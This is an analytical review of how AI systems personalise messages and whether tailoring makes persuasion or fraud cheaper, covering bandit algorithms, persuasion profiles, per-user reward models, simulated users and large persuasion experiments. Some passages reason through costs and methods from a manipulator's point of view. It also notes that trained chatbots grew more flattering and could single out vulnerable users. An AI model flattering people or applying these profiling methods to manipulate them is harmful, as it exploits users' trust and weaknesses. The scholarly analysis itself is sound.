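If people differ in a few familiar ways, a system only has to work out which kind of person it is dealing with, rather than learn about each person from scratch.

Suppose data from earlier users has shown that people fall into four equally common types. For each type there is a particular kind of message, or probe, that succeeds with probability 0.7 on people of that type and 0.3 on everyone else. A new user has a 25 per cent chance of being type A, which makes the odds 1 to 3. If the probe for type A succeeds, the odds rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If it fails, they fall by the same factor. A failure therefore cancels a success, and only the number of net successes matters. After four net successes:

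odds of type A = 1/3 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 9.9 to 1

This is a probability of about 91 per cent. When the person is type A, each trial adds an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 net successes, so reaching four takes about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 trials.

That calculation assumes the system happened to start with the right probe. If it has to guess where to start, and then always uses the probe for whichever type is currently most probable, it needs about 15 trials on average to assign one type a probability of at least 91 per cent. At one conversation a day, this takes about two weeks.

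The example assumes that the types exist, that the system already knows them, and that they differ this much. The number of trials depends heavily on the third assumption. A difference as large as 70 against 30 per cent is easy to detect even without knowing the types, since the formula for a single person requires only 21 trials of each approach. If each probe instead succeeded 55 per cent of the time on its own type and 45 per cent on the others, the system would need 17 net successes to be equally sure, which would take about 170 trials for a person of the type it was testing. This is still far fewer than the 800 needed to compare just two approaches with a similar difference, but it is nearly six months of daily conversations.

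The second assumption requires a lot of data. To discover the types, a developer needs repeated responses from each person, and enough people to tell a real type from a coincidence. A company with millions of regular users has these records and can spread the cost of analysing them across those users. A fraudster who loses most targets after a few messages does not have them, so he would have to buy or copy what others have learned.

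*The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* makes similar assumptions in simulating text messages to patients who miss their medication. In the simulation, a message helps only if it addresses the patient's reason for missing doses, such as forgetfulness or worry about side effects. A system that learned which reason applied to each patient raised the share of doses taken by 5 to 14 percentage points compared with existing methods. This is a useful estimate of what a system could gain if patients differed in this way, but the simulation assumes this difference and isn't evidence for it.

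### Bandit algorithms and persuasion profiles

A system can also start using what it has learned before it has finished testing. Programs that do this are called bandit algorithms, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds must divide his coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. According to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), marketers and online shops have increasingly used these algorithms over the past decade to target advertisements and adjust prices.

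Kaptein and van Halteren explain one version using an office building that wants visitors to take the revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A screen shows each visitor one of several messages. Suppose the message citing an authority works 70 per cent of the time over all visitors, but has worked only 30 per cent of the time on a particular woman. The best estimate for her lies between the two:

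estimate = (k + Mμ) ÷ (n + M)

Here k is the number of successes in n attempts on her, μ is the success rate with other people, and M is the number of attempts that other people's results count for. Suppose M is 10 and μ is 70 per cent. If the message has worked on her 3 times out of 10, the estimate is (3 + 7) ÷ 20, or 50 per cent. If it has worked 30 times out of 100, the estimate falls to 34 per cent, because her own record now outweighs other people's.

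For each message, the system draws a random number from the range of success rates that are still plausible, then shows the message with the highest draw. It doesn't just show the message with the highest estimate, because that estimate might be the result of a lucky start. A message it has seldom tried has a wide range, so it is sometimes shown, but one that has failed many times rarely is. The system therefore experiments less as it gathers evidence.

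Kaptein and van Halteren call the collection of estimates for one person a persuasion profile. It records which kinds of appeal have worked on that person, whereas an ordinary profile records facts such as age and occupation. They suggest that a persuasion profile could predict responses in other contexts too, because an appeal to authority can be used to promote exercise as easily as to promote a book. If so, a shop could sell its customers' persuasion profiles to a company that had never dealt with those customers. Their trial tested only one kind of request, so it provides no evidence that the profiles transfer to other contexts.

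The bandit algorithms most common in digital health trials also optimise for the immediate response, choosing whatever is likely to work best in the current situation. If a misleading offer produces a sale today but drives the customer away next month, the algorithm counts the offer as a success unless its designers have included the later loss in the score.

IntelligentPooling, the system built by Tomkins and colleagues, treats each person's response as the population average plus a personal deviation, and estimates from the data how large those deviations tend to be. It relies mostly on the average when users are alike, and gives more weight to each person's own record when they differ.

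The researchers tested IntelligentPooling in simulated trials of 32 users each, based on HeartSteps data. Its regret, the benefit lost by not always making the best choice, was 26 per cent lower than that of a rival method that also shared data between users. In one simulation, the users belonged to two hidden types. The best policy would have sent walking suggestions to the first type in 75 per cent of situations and to the second in 25 per cent. IntelligentPooling sent them in 59 and 36 per cent of situations, while a system that treated everyone alike sent them in 49 and 46 per cent. IntelligentPooling had begun to separate the types, but its choices over the ten weeks were still, on average, well short of the best ones.

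### Trials with real people

Kaptein and van Halteren tested their system by sending reminders to customers of a commercial exercise service who had not uploaded data from their activity monitors. Tomkins and colleagues ran IntelligentPooling in a small pilot with people who had high blood pressure. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) used a bandit algorithm to choose daily texts for people with diabetes, and electronic pill bottles to record whether they took their tablets. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) tried to get people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more.

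| Trial | People | Data per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and van Halteren | 1,129 | About 9 reminders | Success rate of 26.3% with adaptive reminders, 25.6% with random ones and 28.5% with the standard one |
| Tomkins and colleagues | 10 | At most 450 decision points, about 23% of them usable | The system ran reliably; no claim of a health benefit |
| Lauffenburger and colleagues | 60, of whom 29 received texts | About 177 texts | Adherence 13.6 percentage points higher than with no texts |
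| Aguilera and colleagues | 168 | 168 days, with some data missing | Daily steps up 19% with adaptive texts, 1.6% with random texts and 3.9% with a weekly question about mood |

The exercise reminders show what happens when a system has too little data on each person. The system chose among four kinds of reminder, so nine reminders allowed only two or three trials of each. It also learned little from other people. The researchers set its starting estimates in line with a pretest on 80 people, but by their formula those estimates carried only as much weight as about one and a half reminders. The adaptive reminders lost their effect more slowly than the standard reminder and the kind that had scored best in the pretest. But they did not clearly do better than reminders chosen at random (p = 0.13), so the benefit may have come from variety rather than from learning about the individual.

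Tomkins and colleagues had around 100 usable decision points per person. When they analysed the pilot data with a method that learned from each person separately, the estimates hardly moved from their starting values. Estimates from methods that pooled data across people moved much faster. Ten people are too few to show that the pooled estimates led to better decisions, but the sample-size formula predicts the separate method's failure.

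Aguilera and colleagues report the most impressive gain, comparing adaptive texts with random ones, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The random group received no motivational message on 24 per cent of occasions, compared with 9 per cent in the adaptive group, so some of the gain may have come from sending more messages. The adaptive group also averaged 2,277 steps on the first day, against 3,471 in the random group, so it had more room to improve. Among participants recruited online, the adaptive group did not improve significantly faster than the others.

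A system could also beat random messages without learning about individuals, by finding which messages work best on most people and sending those more often. To tell the difference, researchers would need another group that received the best message for the average person. Kaptein and van Halteren came close with their pretested reminder, but readers had chosen it on a questionnaire, and it did worse in practice than the standard reminder.

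Lauffenburger and colleagues deliberately left out a group receiving generic texts, so their result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. They did, however, sort the 29 patients by which messages worked best on them. Nine did best with feedback on their own record of taking tablets, and four with either feedback or messages that mentioned loved ones. The other 16 responded equally well to every kind of message. The groups are small and the analysis was exploratory, but if most people are like those 16, a manipulator has little to gain from finding out which kind of message works best on each person.

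All these participants had agreed to receive help with something they presumably wanted to do. People who don't want to be influenced may respond less and leave sooner, which would slow learning further. On the other hand, these systems chose from short lists of prepared messages and learned from a single measurement each time, such as a step count or a missed tablet. Someone talking to a chatbot may explain in one reply why an appeal failed, and a language model can use that explanation in its next message.

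## How a model trained on many users adapts to one

Training a separate language model for each user would cost too much, and few users supply enough data for it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, say this typically takes thousands of answers per person. Developers instead train one model on data from many people and add something small for each user, such as text in the prompt, a record of past attempts, a few numbers, or a small set of extra weights. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pictured personalised chatbots as branches of a single model, each starting from a compact numerical description of its user.

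### A profile in the prompt

A language model's reply depends on all the text it receives, so a company can adapt the reply by placing a description of the user before the conversation. This description is ordinary text, and it is the only thing specific to the user. The model's weights stay the same, and its ability to use the description comes from its general training. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), most deployed systems personalise this way.

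The method needs no trials, so it can shape the first message. However, the model must process extra text for every reply. In the PRISM-X experiment, a description of someone's age, sex and employment took 175 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fuller summary of their preferences took 581. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the fuller summary would add about 0.06 cents to each reply, or 58 cents for someone who receives 1,000 replies a year.

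The profile's benefit is less clear. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, who talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model and another a Llama model with the person's profile in its prompt. The other two had extra training on the PRISM ratings. Participants preferred the ordinary model's first reply 22.0 per cent of the time and the profiled model's 17.7 per cent.

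Much of this penalty came from length. The profiled model wrote shorter replies, and people tended to choose longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, the profile no longer made a significant difference to people's choices. These were fairly small models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of the same profile. But *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that current models still often misjudge which of two answers suits a particular user. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was right no more than 76 per cent of the time in any domain, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

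Examples may be more useful than descriptions. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding 16 examples from a PRISM user to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 0.26 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1. But examples are longer than a summary, so they take more computation to process with every reply.

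### A record of which approaches worked

A company can also store what it has tried on someone and how they responded, then add that record to the prompt. The record resembles Kaptein and van Halteren's persuasion profile, except that a language model can use written explanations as well as success rates.

Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, describe such a system for selling car insurance renewals. The system talks to each customer at least once a year and stores four kinds of memory from the conversation, including a session memory and a concession memory. The session memory holds a summary of the conversation, the customer's profile and whether the sale succeeded. The concession memory holds the opening price, the discounts the customer asked for, the agent's offers and the outcome. If a customer rejected every argument last year but accepted a small discount, the system would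 therefore have a record of that at the next renewal.

The latent state is a set of estimates of how persuadable the customer is, including their trust, their sensitivity to price and how close they are to deciding. MERIT updates trust gradually:

new trust = γ × old trust + (1 − γ) × latest signal

A single friendly message from the customer changes the trust value only slightly. For example, if γ is 0.9 and trust is at 0.5, a message that suggests a value of 0.9 raises it to 0.54.

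MERIT's strategy and outcome memory holds a weight for each kind of appeal, such as logical, emotional or based on the insurer's credibility. When the customer seems to be moving towards a decision, MERIT raises the weight of the appeal it has just used. The "outcome" is mostly a language model's estimate of the customer's readiness after each turn, so the system gets far more feedback than it would from one renewal a year.

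MERIT also builds a library of explanations for each customer. For each of the agent's turns in the earliest 80 per cent of the customer's conversations, the model writes three possible replies. A second model, GPT-5, picks the most persuasive and explains why it suits that customer. MERIT adds the eight most relevant explanations to the prompt before each new reply. The dataset contains 336 messages per customer, about half of them from the agent, so the library covers roughly 134 turns. If writing and judging three replies costs 1 cent, the library costs about $1.34 per customer for some ten years of conversations.

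An AI judge rated the persuasive appeal of the replies from 1 to 5. With a small Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, MERIT scored 4.10, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory. With the much stronger GLM-5.1, it scored 4.74, compared with 3.52 without memory. But a rival system that only kept a running summary of past conversations scored 4.68 with GLM-5.1, almost as high as MERIT with its four memories and library.

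MERIT was tested on 60 invented customers, not real ones. Language models wrote most of the customers' lines, and people wrote some. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped generate these lines and also judged the results. Three human annotators compared MERIT's replies with those of the running-summary system, with both systems using the small model. They preferred MERIT's for progress towards a sale in 51 of 75 cases, but they were assessing the sales talk rather than deciding whether to buy insurance themselves.

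Kirti and colleagues also removed the memories and the library from MERIT one at a time, and the small model's score fell to between 2.24 and 2.57 each time. They conclude that every part is essential. However, the model scored 3.25 with no memory at all, so the incomplete MERIT prompts may themselves have hurt its performance.

### A few numbers for each user

To train a chatbot, developers commonly show people pairs of replies and ask which they prefer. They then train a reward model, which predicts how well a reply will score, and use it to improve the chatbot. An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone. A personalised one splits the score into parts:

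score for this user = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

The features f describe the reply, and the developer uses everyone's choices to learn how to calculate them. Only the weights w are specific to the user.

Suppose there are two features, reassurance and evidence. Reply A scores 3 for reassurance and 1 for evidence, while reply B scores 1 and 3. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

score of A = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

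score of B = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The model turns the difference of 1.2 into a probability that this user prefers A:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2) ≈ 77 per cent

A new user might start with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which give both replies a score of 2. If she chooses B, the system lowers her weight for reassurance and raises her weight for evidence, say to 0.3 and 0.7. It then predicts a 69 per cent chance that she would choose B again. Her choice also changes the predicted score of every other reply, because every reply has some amount of reassurance and evidence, so the system has to estimate two numbers about her rather than her reaction to each possible message.

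To use the weights, a company can have its model write several replies and send the one with the highest score for that user. This multiplies the computation needed for each reply sent. The company can also train the model to take the user's vector, or list of numbers, as an extra input.

Training finds the features without anyone choosing them in advance. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the features their method found, the labels included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate. This is unsurprising, since they had trained the method on simulated users with preferences of that kind. A manipulator could use such features to decide how to word a message, but not to learn what someone fears.

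Researchers have developed several ways of finding a new user's weights. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a trained network to convert a person's answers directly into a vector. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, fits the weights much as in the example and chooses the questions too. It asks about the pair of replies whose result it is least sure of, and 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a similar weighted sum and tested how well it predicted choices that new users had made between pairs of replies:

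| People in the test | Answers from each new user | Same model for everyone | Variational preference learning | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Paid raters of summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

LoRe gained ten percentage points on PRISM from about four answers per person, but only 2.4 points from 50 answers on the summaries. Variational preference learning did worse than no personalisation in both tests with real people, but in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users it roughly matched PReF after five answers and was only slightly worse after ten. Published methods therefore need somewhere between 4 and 50 answers, and how much they gain depends heavily on the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference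 Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a newer method that stores a range of plausible values for each user instead of a single estimate, so that the system can account for how little data it has on someone.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of replies so that the system could learn their weights, then 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default reply and a version personalised for them. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time. But some of the changes may have been ones most people would like. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third version, adapted to the average volunteer.

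PRISM-X compared two specially trained models with an ordinary one. The pooled model learned from everyone's ratings together. The personalised model learned from the same ratings but also received a vector for each user, equivalent to ten tokens of input. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it, so pooling accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. Participants also said they would pay 33 cents more for a weekly subscription to the pooled model than to the ordinary one, and 43 cents more for the personalised model.

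The vectors might have been weaker because they came from two-year-old ratings, but 92 per cent of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences in 2023 was still true. The more likely explanation is that most people like much the same things in a chatbot. Both trained models became more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, because people rated such replies more highly. A system that learns from ratings can learn to single out vulnerable users without anyone intending it.

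### Extra weights for each user

Developers can also change the model itself for each user by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, to the shared model. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A large model's weights are mostly arranged in big grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, which together contain far fewer numbers than the original.

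In a model with 32 layers, a developer might adapt two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 in each layer. A full copy of one grid has about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 used to adapt it have 65,536 between them. The whole adapter therefore has 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million numbers, and takes up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per number. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month and a full copy of the model has 8 billion parameters.

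| Stored for each user | Size | Size for a million users | Monthly storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weights for a reward model | 20 bytes | 20 megabytes | Less than 1 cent |
| A written profile of 581 tokens | About 2.3 kilobytes | 2.3 gigabytes | 5 cents |
| A LoRA adapter | 8.4 megabytes | 8.4 terabytes | $168 |
| A full copy of the model | 16 gigabytes | 16 petabytes | $320,000 |

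Training an adapter is also cheap. Suppose a user has 100 past exchanges of 500 tokens each, and the developer trains on them three times, for a total of 150,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 7.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations. A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would take 36 seconds. If the chip costs $2 an hour, this is 2 cents per user, or $20,000 for a million users. Retraining every adapter weekly would cost about $1 per user per year. The developer would also have to load the right adapter each time a user wrote, which makes it harder to serve many people at once on the same chip.

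The bigger problem is data, because one person's answers have to determine 4.2 million numbers instead of ten. *EXACT* (2026) tested reward models with a separate adapter for each of ten PRISM users, who had supplied about 20 comparisons each. These reward models predicted the users' choices between 50 and 59 per cent of the time, depending on the underlying model, which is little or no better than chance. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, a Llama model with adapters trained on eight examples per user scored lower on all five measures than the same model with those examples in its prompt, although two of the differences were tiny.

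Pooling across users can reduce the amount of data each one must supply. *PRISP* (2026) describes an earlier method, Per-Pcs, that assembles a new user's adapter by merging adapters from other people. The company then only has to work out which existing adapters suit the new user. Training a separate adapter from scratch might be worthwhile for someone who has used an assistant every day for a year, but a fraudster would have no data to train one for someone they had just contacted.

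### Rehearsing on simulated users

Comparing two approaches on a real person can take 800 conversations, or over two years at one a day. If a language model could imitate the person accurately, a manipulator could hold those conversations with the model overnight and approach the real person only once. At 5 cents each, the simulated conversations would still cost $40 per person, or $40 million for a million people, so simulation would make sense only for valuable targets unless it needed far fewer conversations.

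*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how closely a model can imitate someone. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments, and repeated these tasks two weeks later. For each participant, a model used some of this information to predict their other answers. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

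| Basis for predicting answers to a national social survey | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Demographic facts predicted people's answers hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common one. The interviews raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and a manipulator wouldn't need the full two hours of them. Accuracy was still 67.1 per cent when a random 80 per cent of each transcript was removed. That leaves about 1,300 words, which a regular chatbot user could easily write in a week, although probably not on such revealing subjects.

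Accuracy figures from this research can sound more impressive than they are. The first version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as participants repeating their own answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built "digital twins" of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, or 87.7 per cent as accurate as the people themselves when retested. But that test compared the twins with random guessing, which is easy to beat. In Park and colleagues' survey, random guessing scored 35 per cent, while always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3 per cent.

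The simulations did much worse on decisions involving real money, such as how much to share with a stranger in an economic game. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on surveys and two-hour interviews about participants' lives were wrong by 0.29 on average. That was no better than simulations based on demographics, which were wrong by 0.27, or predicting the average choice for everyone, which was wrong by 0.28.

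The five experiments came closer to testing persuasion, because researchers showed participants different versions of a text or situation and measured how their responses changed. The best simulations exaggerated these effects by a median factor of 4.9. A manipulator who tested a message on such simulations would expect it to work far better than it did on real people. They could also badly underestimate how many real trials they needed, because that number grows with the square of the exaggeration. An approach that appeared to need 20 trials could need 480.

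The simulations were better at distinguishing the experiments with large effects from those with small ones, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments. Five studies are weak evidence, but they suggest that rehearsal could help someone discard the least promising ideas. Rehearsal can still produce a false effect. In one experiment, the real participants showed no significant response, but simulations based on demographics showed a positive response and those based on surveys showed a negative one.

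A simulation may also fail to represent the individual at all. Park and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that simulations based on demographics resemble a generic person more than the person they are meant to imitate. These simulations agreed with one that had no personal information 75 per cent of the time, but with the real participant only 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys reversed the pattern, agreeing with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the participant 73 per cent. Rehearsing on a simulation is therefore of little use to someone who has only a data broker's file on the target.

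Kirk and colleagues tested simulated users on personalisation by having GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using the person's demographics and their own written account of their values and preferences. In aggregate, the simulated users ranked the four models almost exactly as the real ones had, but they were much less accurate for individuals. When they held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite model 32.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. When they read the real conversations, they picked it 40.1 per cent of the time. By comparison, the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. The simulated users who read the real conversations also wrongly ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models with longer profiles might do better.

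Rehearsal with simulated users looks more promising for learning what people have in common. PReF learned its features entirely from simulated users. When Shenfeld and colleagues then tried it on their 28 volunteers, it needed only 15 answers from each volunteer to find that person's weights. A developer could therefore train the shared part of a system cheaply on simulated users, then learn about each person by talking to them.

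### Preferring an answer and acting on it

Most of the methods described here have a more basic limitation as tools of manipulation. Researchers tested them on predicting or producing answers that people like, not on changing what people believe or decide. These can be quite different, since a chatbot that agrees with everything a man says about vaccines may get his highest rating because it doesn't try to change his mind.

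People's stated preferences don't predict their immediate behaviour very well. In PRISM-X, participants' top-rated model was also the one they spoke to first, or wrote to most, only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time. With four models, chance would produce about 25 per cent.

In principle, a company could apply the same mathematics to decisions by replacing "which reply did you prefer?" with "did the user renew?" and fitting each user's weights to the results. But it would learn more slowly, because renewals are infrequent and depend on much besides the company's approach. In a side-by-side comparison, the person's mood and circumstances affect both replies equally, and a volunteer can make 15 comparisons in one sitting. The 4 to 50 answers that these methods need therefore don't indicate how many decisions a manipulator would have to observe.

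Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to select persuasive replies rather than popular ones, but the model does not learn separate weights for each person. A company could instead learn a user's weights from the replies that user likes and assume the same weights predict what would persuade them. None of the studies above tested that assumption.

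## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

The last premise in the objection from cost is that a tailored conversation must be persuasive enough, compared with a generic one, to justify the cost of tailoring it. In a fair test, the same persuader must deliver both versions, and people must be randomly assigned to one or the other. Few experiments meet both conditions, and the largest of them found a real but very small gain from tailoring.

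### The British experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues, and rated the position again afterwards. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average, people who talked to a model moved about 9.4 points further towards its position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

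The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's prompt. In the second, they trained models on persuasive conversations from the first, about half of which came with personal facts. The facts included the participant's rating and explanation, plus nine other items such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

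For the most elaborate method, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would persuade best. The researchers randomized whether the reward model was given the participant's personal facts.

Over all methods and experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Changes that had nothing to do with the individual made a larger difference:

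| Change | Extra points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 with GPT-4o, 3.60 with GPT-4.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies | 2.32 with open models, 0.63 with commercial ones |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in training (estimated) | 1.59 |
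| Tailoring | 0.43 |

A gain of 0.43 points is less than 5 per cent of the average effect. But the 0.43 points is itself an average, and it doesn't show how the gain was distributed. Tailoring may have moved everyone by 0.43 points, or one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else. The difference matters a great deal to a fraudster, who needs to persuade only a few people.

Personal facts may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for tailoring the message. People who initially disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points on average, partly because they had further to go. That is 5.8 points more than the average for everyone, a difference over 13 times the gain from tailoring. A persuader can identify these people by asking one question.

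The untailored conversations also adapted to each person. The model read and answered the person's messages, and the reward model scored every possible reply based on the conversation so far. A woman who opposes a new railway because of its cost will usually say so within a turn or two. The 0.43-point gain therefore came from adding stored facts to conversations that were already adapting to the listener. This adaptation may explain part of the three-point advantage that conversations had over written messages, although conversations also have room for more arguments.

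### Experiments that favour tailoring

Salvi and colleagues reported a much larger gain in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). They had 820 people debate online against another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal information about the participant. The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against human opponents. Without the information, they were 21.3 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters who received personal information did not clearly benefit from it.

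Both figures compare GPT-4 with people, but the effect of tailoring is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4. Dividing one ratio by the other (1.817 ÷ 1.213) gives odds of moving towards GPT-4's position that are about 50 per cent higher when it has the personal information. If 50 people in 100 would have moved towards the untailored GPT-4, about 60 would have moved towards the tailored one. That would be a large gain, but each condition had only 150 debates. Even the comparison between the tailored GPT-4 and human debaters has an interval of 26 to 161 per cent, so the true gain from tailoring could be far smaller than the estimate.

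Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the personalised messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, two groups of 440 and 804 people rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook and answered a questionnaire on openness to experience. They found an advertisement more persuasive when it suited their level of openness.

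People may respond to such matching even when they know about it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed participants a pop-up warning with advertisements tailored to their personality. The advertisements were still more persuasive than untailored ones.

The Facebook test is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks. Participants said how persuasive they found the advertisements, but people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. The researchers also compared well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, whereas a campaign without tailoring would send everyone the message that works best on average. If a good match scores one point above that message and a bad match scores one point below it, the comparison shows a two-point difference, although tailoring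 adds only one point.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of AI-written advertisement against advertisements written by people, but not against each other. The AI advertisements tailored to personality did about as well as the human ones, winning 51.1 per cent of choices. Those built on general principles such as authority and scarcity won 59.1 per cent. Without a direct comparison, these results do not establish that generic advertisements work better than tailored ones.

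### Experiments that found no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, added facts about each participant to GPT-4's prompt during the study. The tailored political messages were persuasive, but the researchers could not distinguish their effect from that of untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

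These studies cannot rule out a gain as small as 0.43 points. If people's final ratings vary by about 14 points around what their first ratings would predict, as the interval in the British experiments roughly implies, a study would need about 17,000 people per version to detect that gain reliably, by the sample-size formula for comparing two approaches. With 1,000 people per version, it could reliably detect only gains of about 1.75 points or more. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction, though the benefit was around three points in the much larger British experiments.

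Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT study, warned against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's result as proof that AI cannot improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one kind of prompt and already described their result as a possible lower bound on what tailoring could do.

More detailed profiles don't necessarily help. In 2023, Tappin and colleagues found that matching ready-made political advertisements to several of a person's traits persuaded people no more than matching them to one.

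Combining the published studies does not show how much tailoring adds either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference between models and human persuaders, but only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation, and that one came from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

### Messages tailored to the wrong person

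*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored messages with both generic and wrongly tailored ones. Each American participant saw six short posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. People wrote three of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one written for someone of the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one written for someone with the opposite characteristics. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

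In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts each received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 per cent and wrongly tailored posts 11.0 per cent. Tailoring raised donations by 23 per cent over the generic posts, or about a quarter of a cent per post.

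GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so better AI writing cannot explain why the results differed. The human posts had changed, because for the second study the researchers paid people to write for their own demographic group and offered prizes for the most successful appeals. But they found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring increased donations. The posts competed for the same ten cents, so a tailored post could gain by taking money from another charity, and we can't tell whether tailoring all six posts would have raised the total donated.

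Participants in the second study rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. They rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55, so tailoring evidently changed the posts enough to put off the wrong reader.

How a system uses a profile also matters. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit posts. Human judges found replies more persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and some of the user's earlier posts. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to a hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

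### Quantity of information

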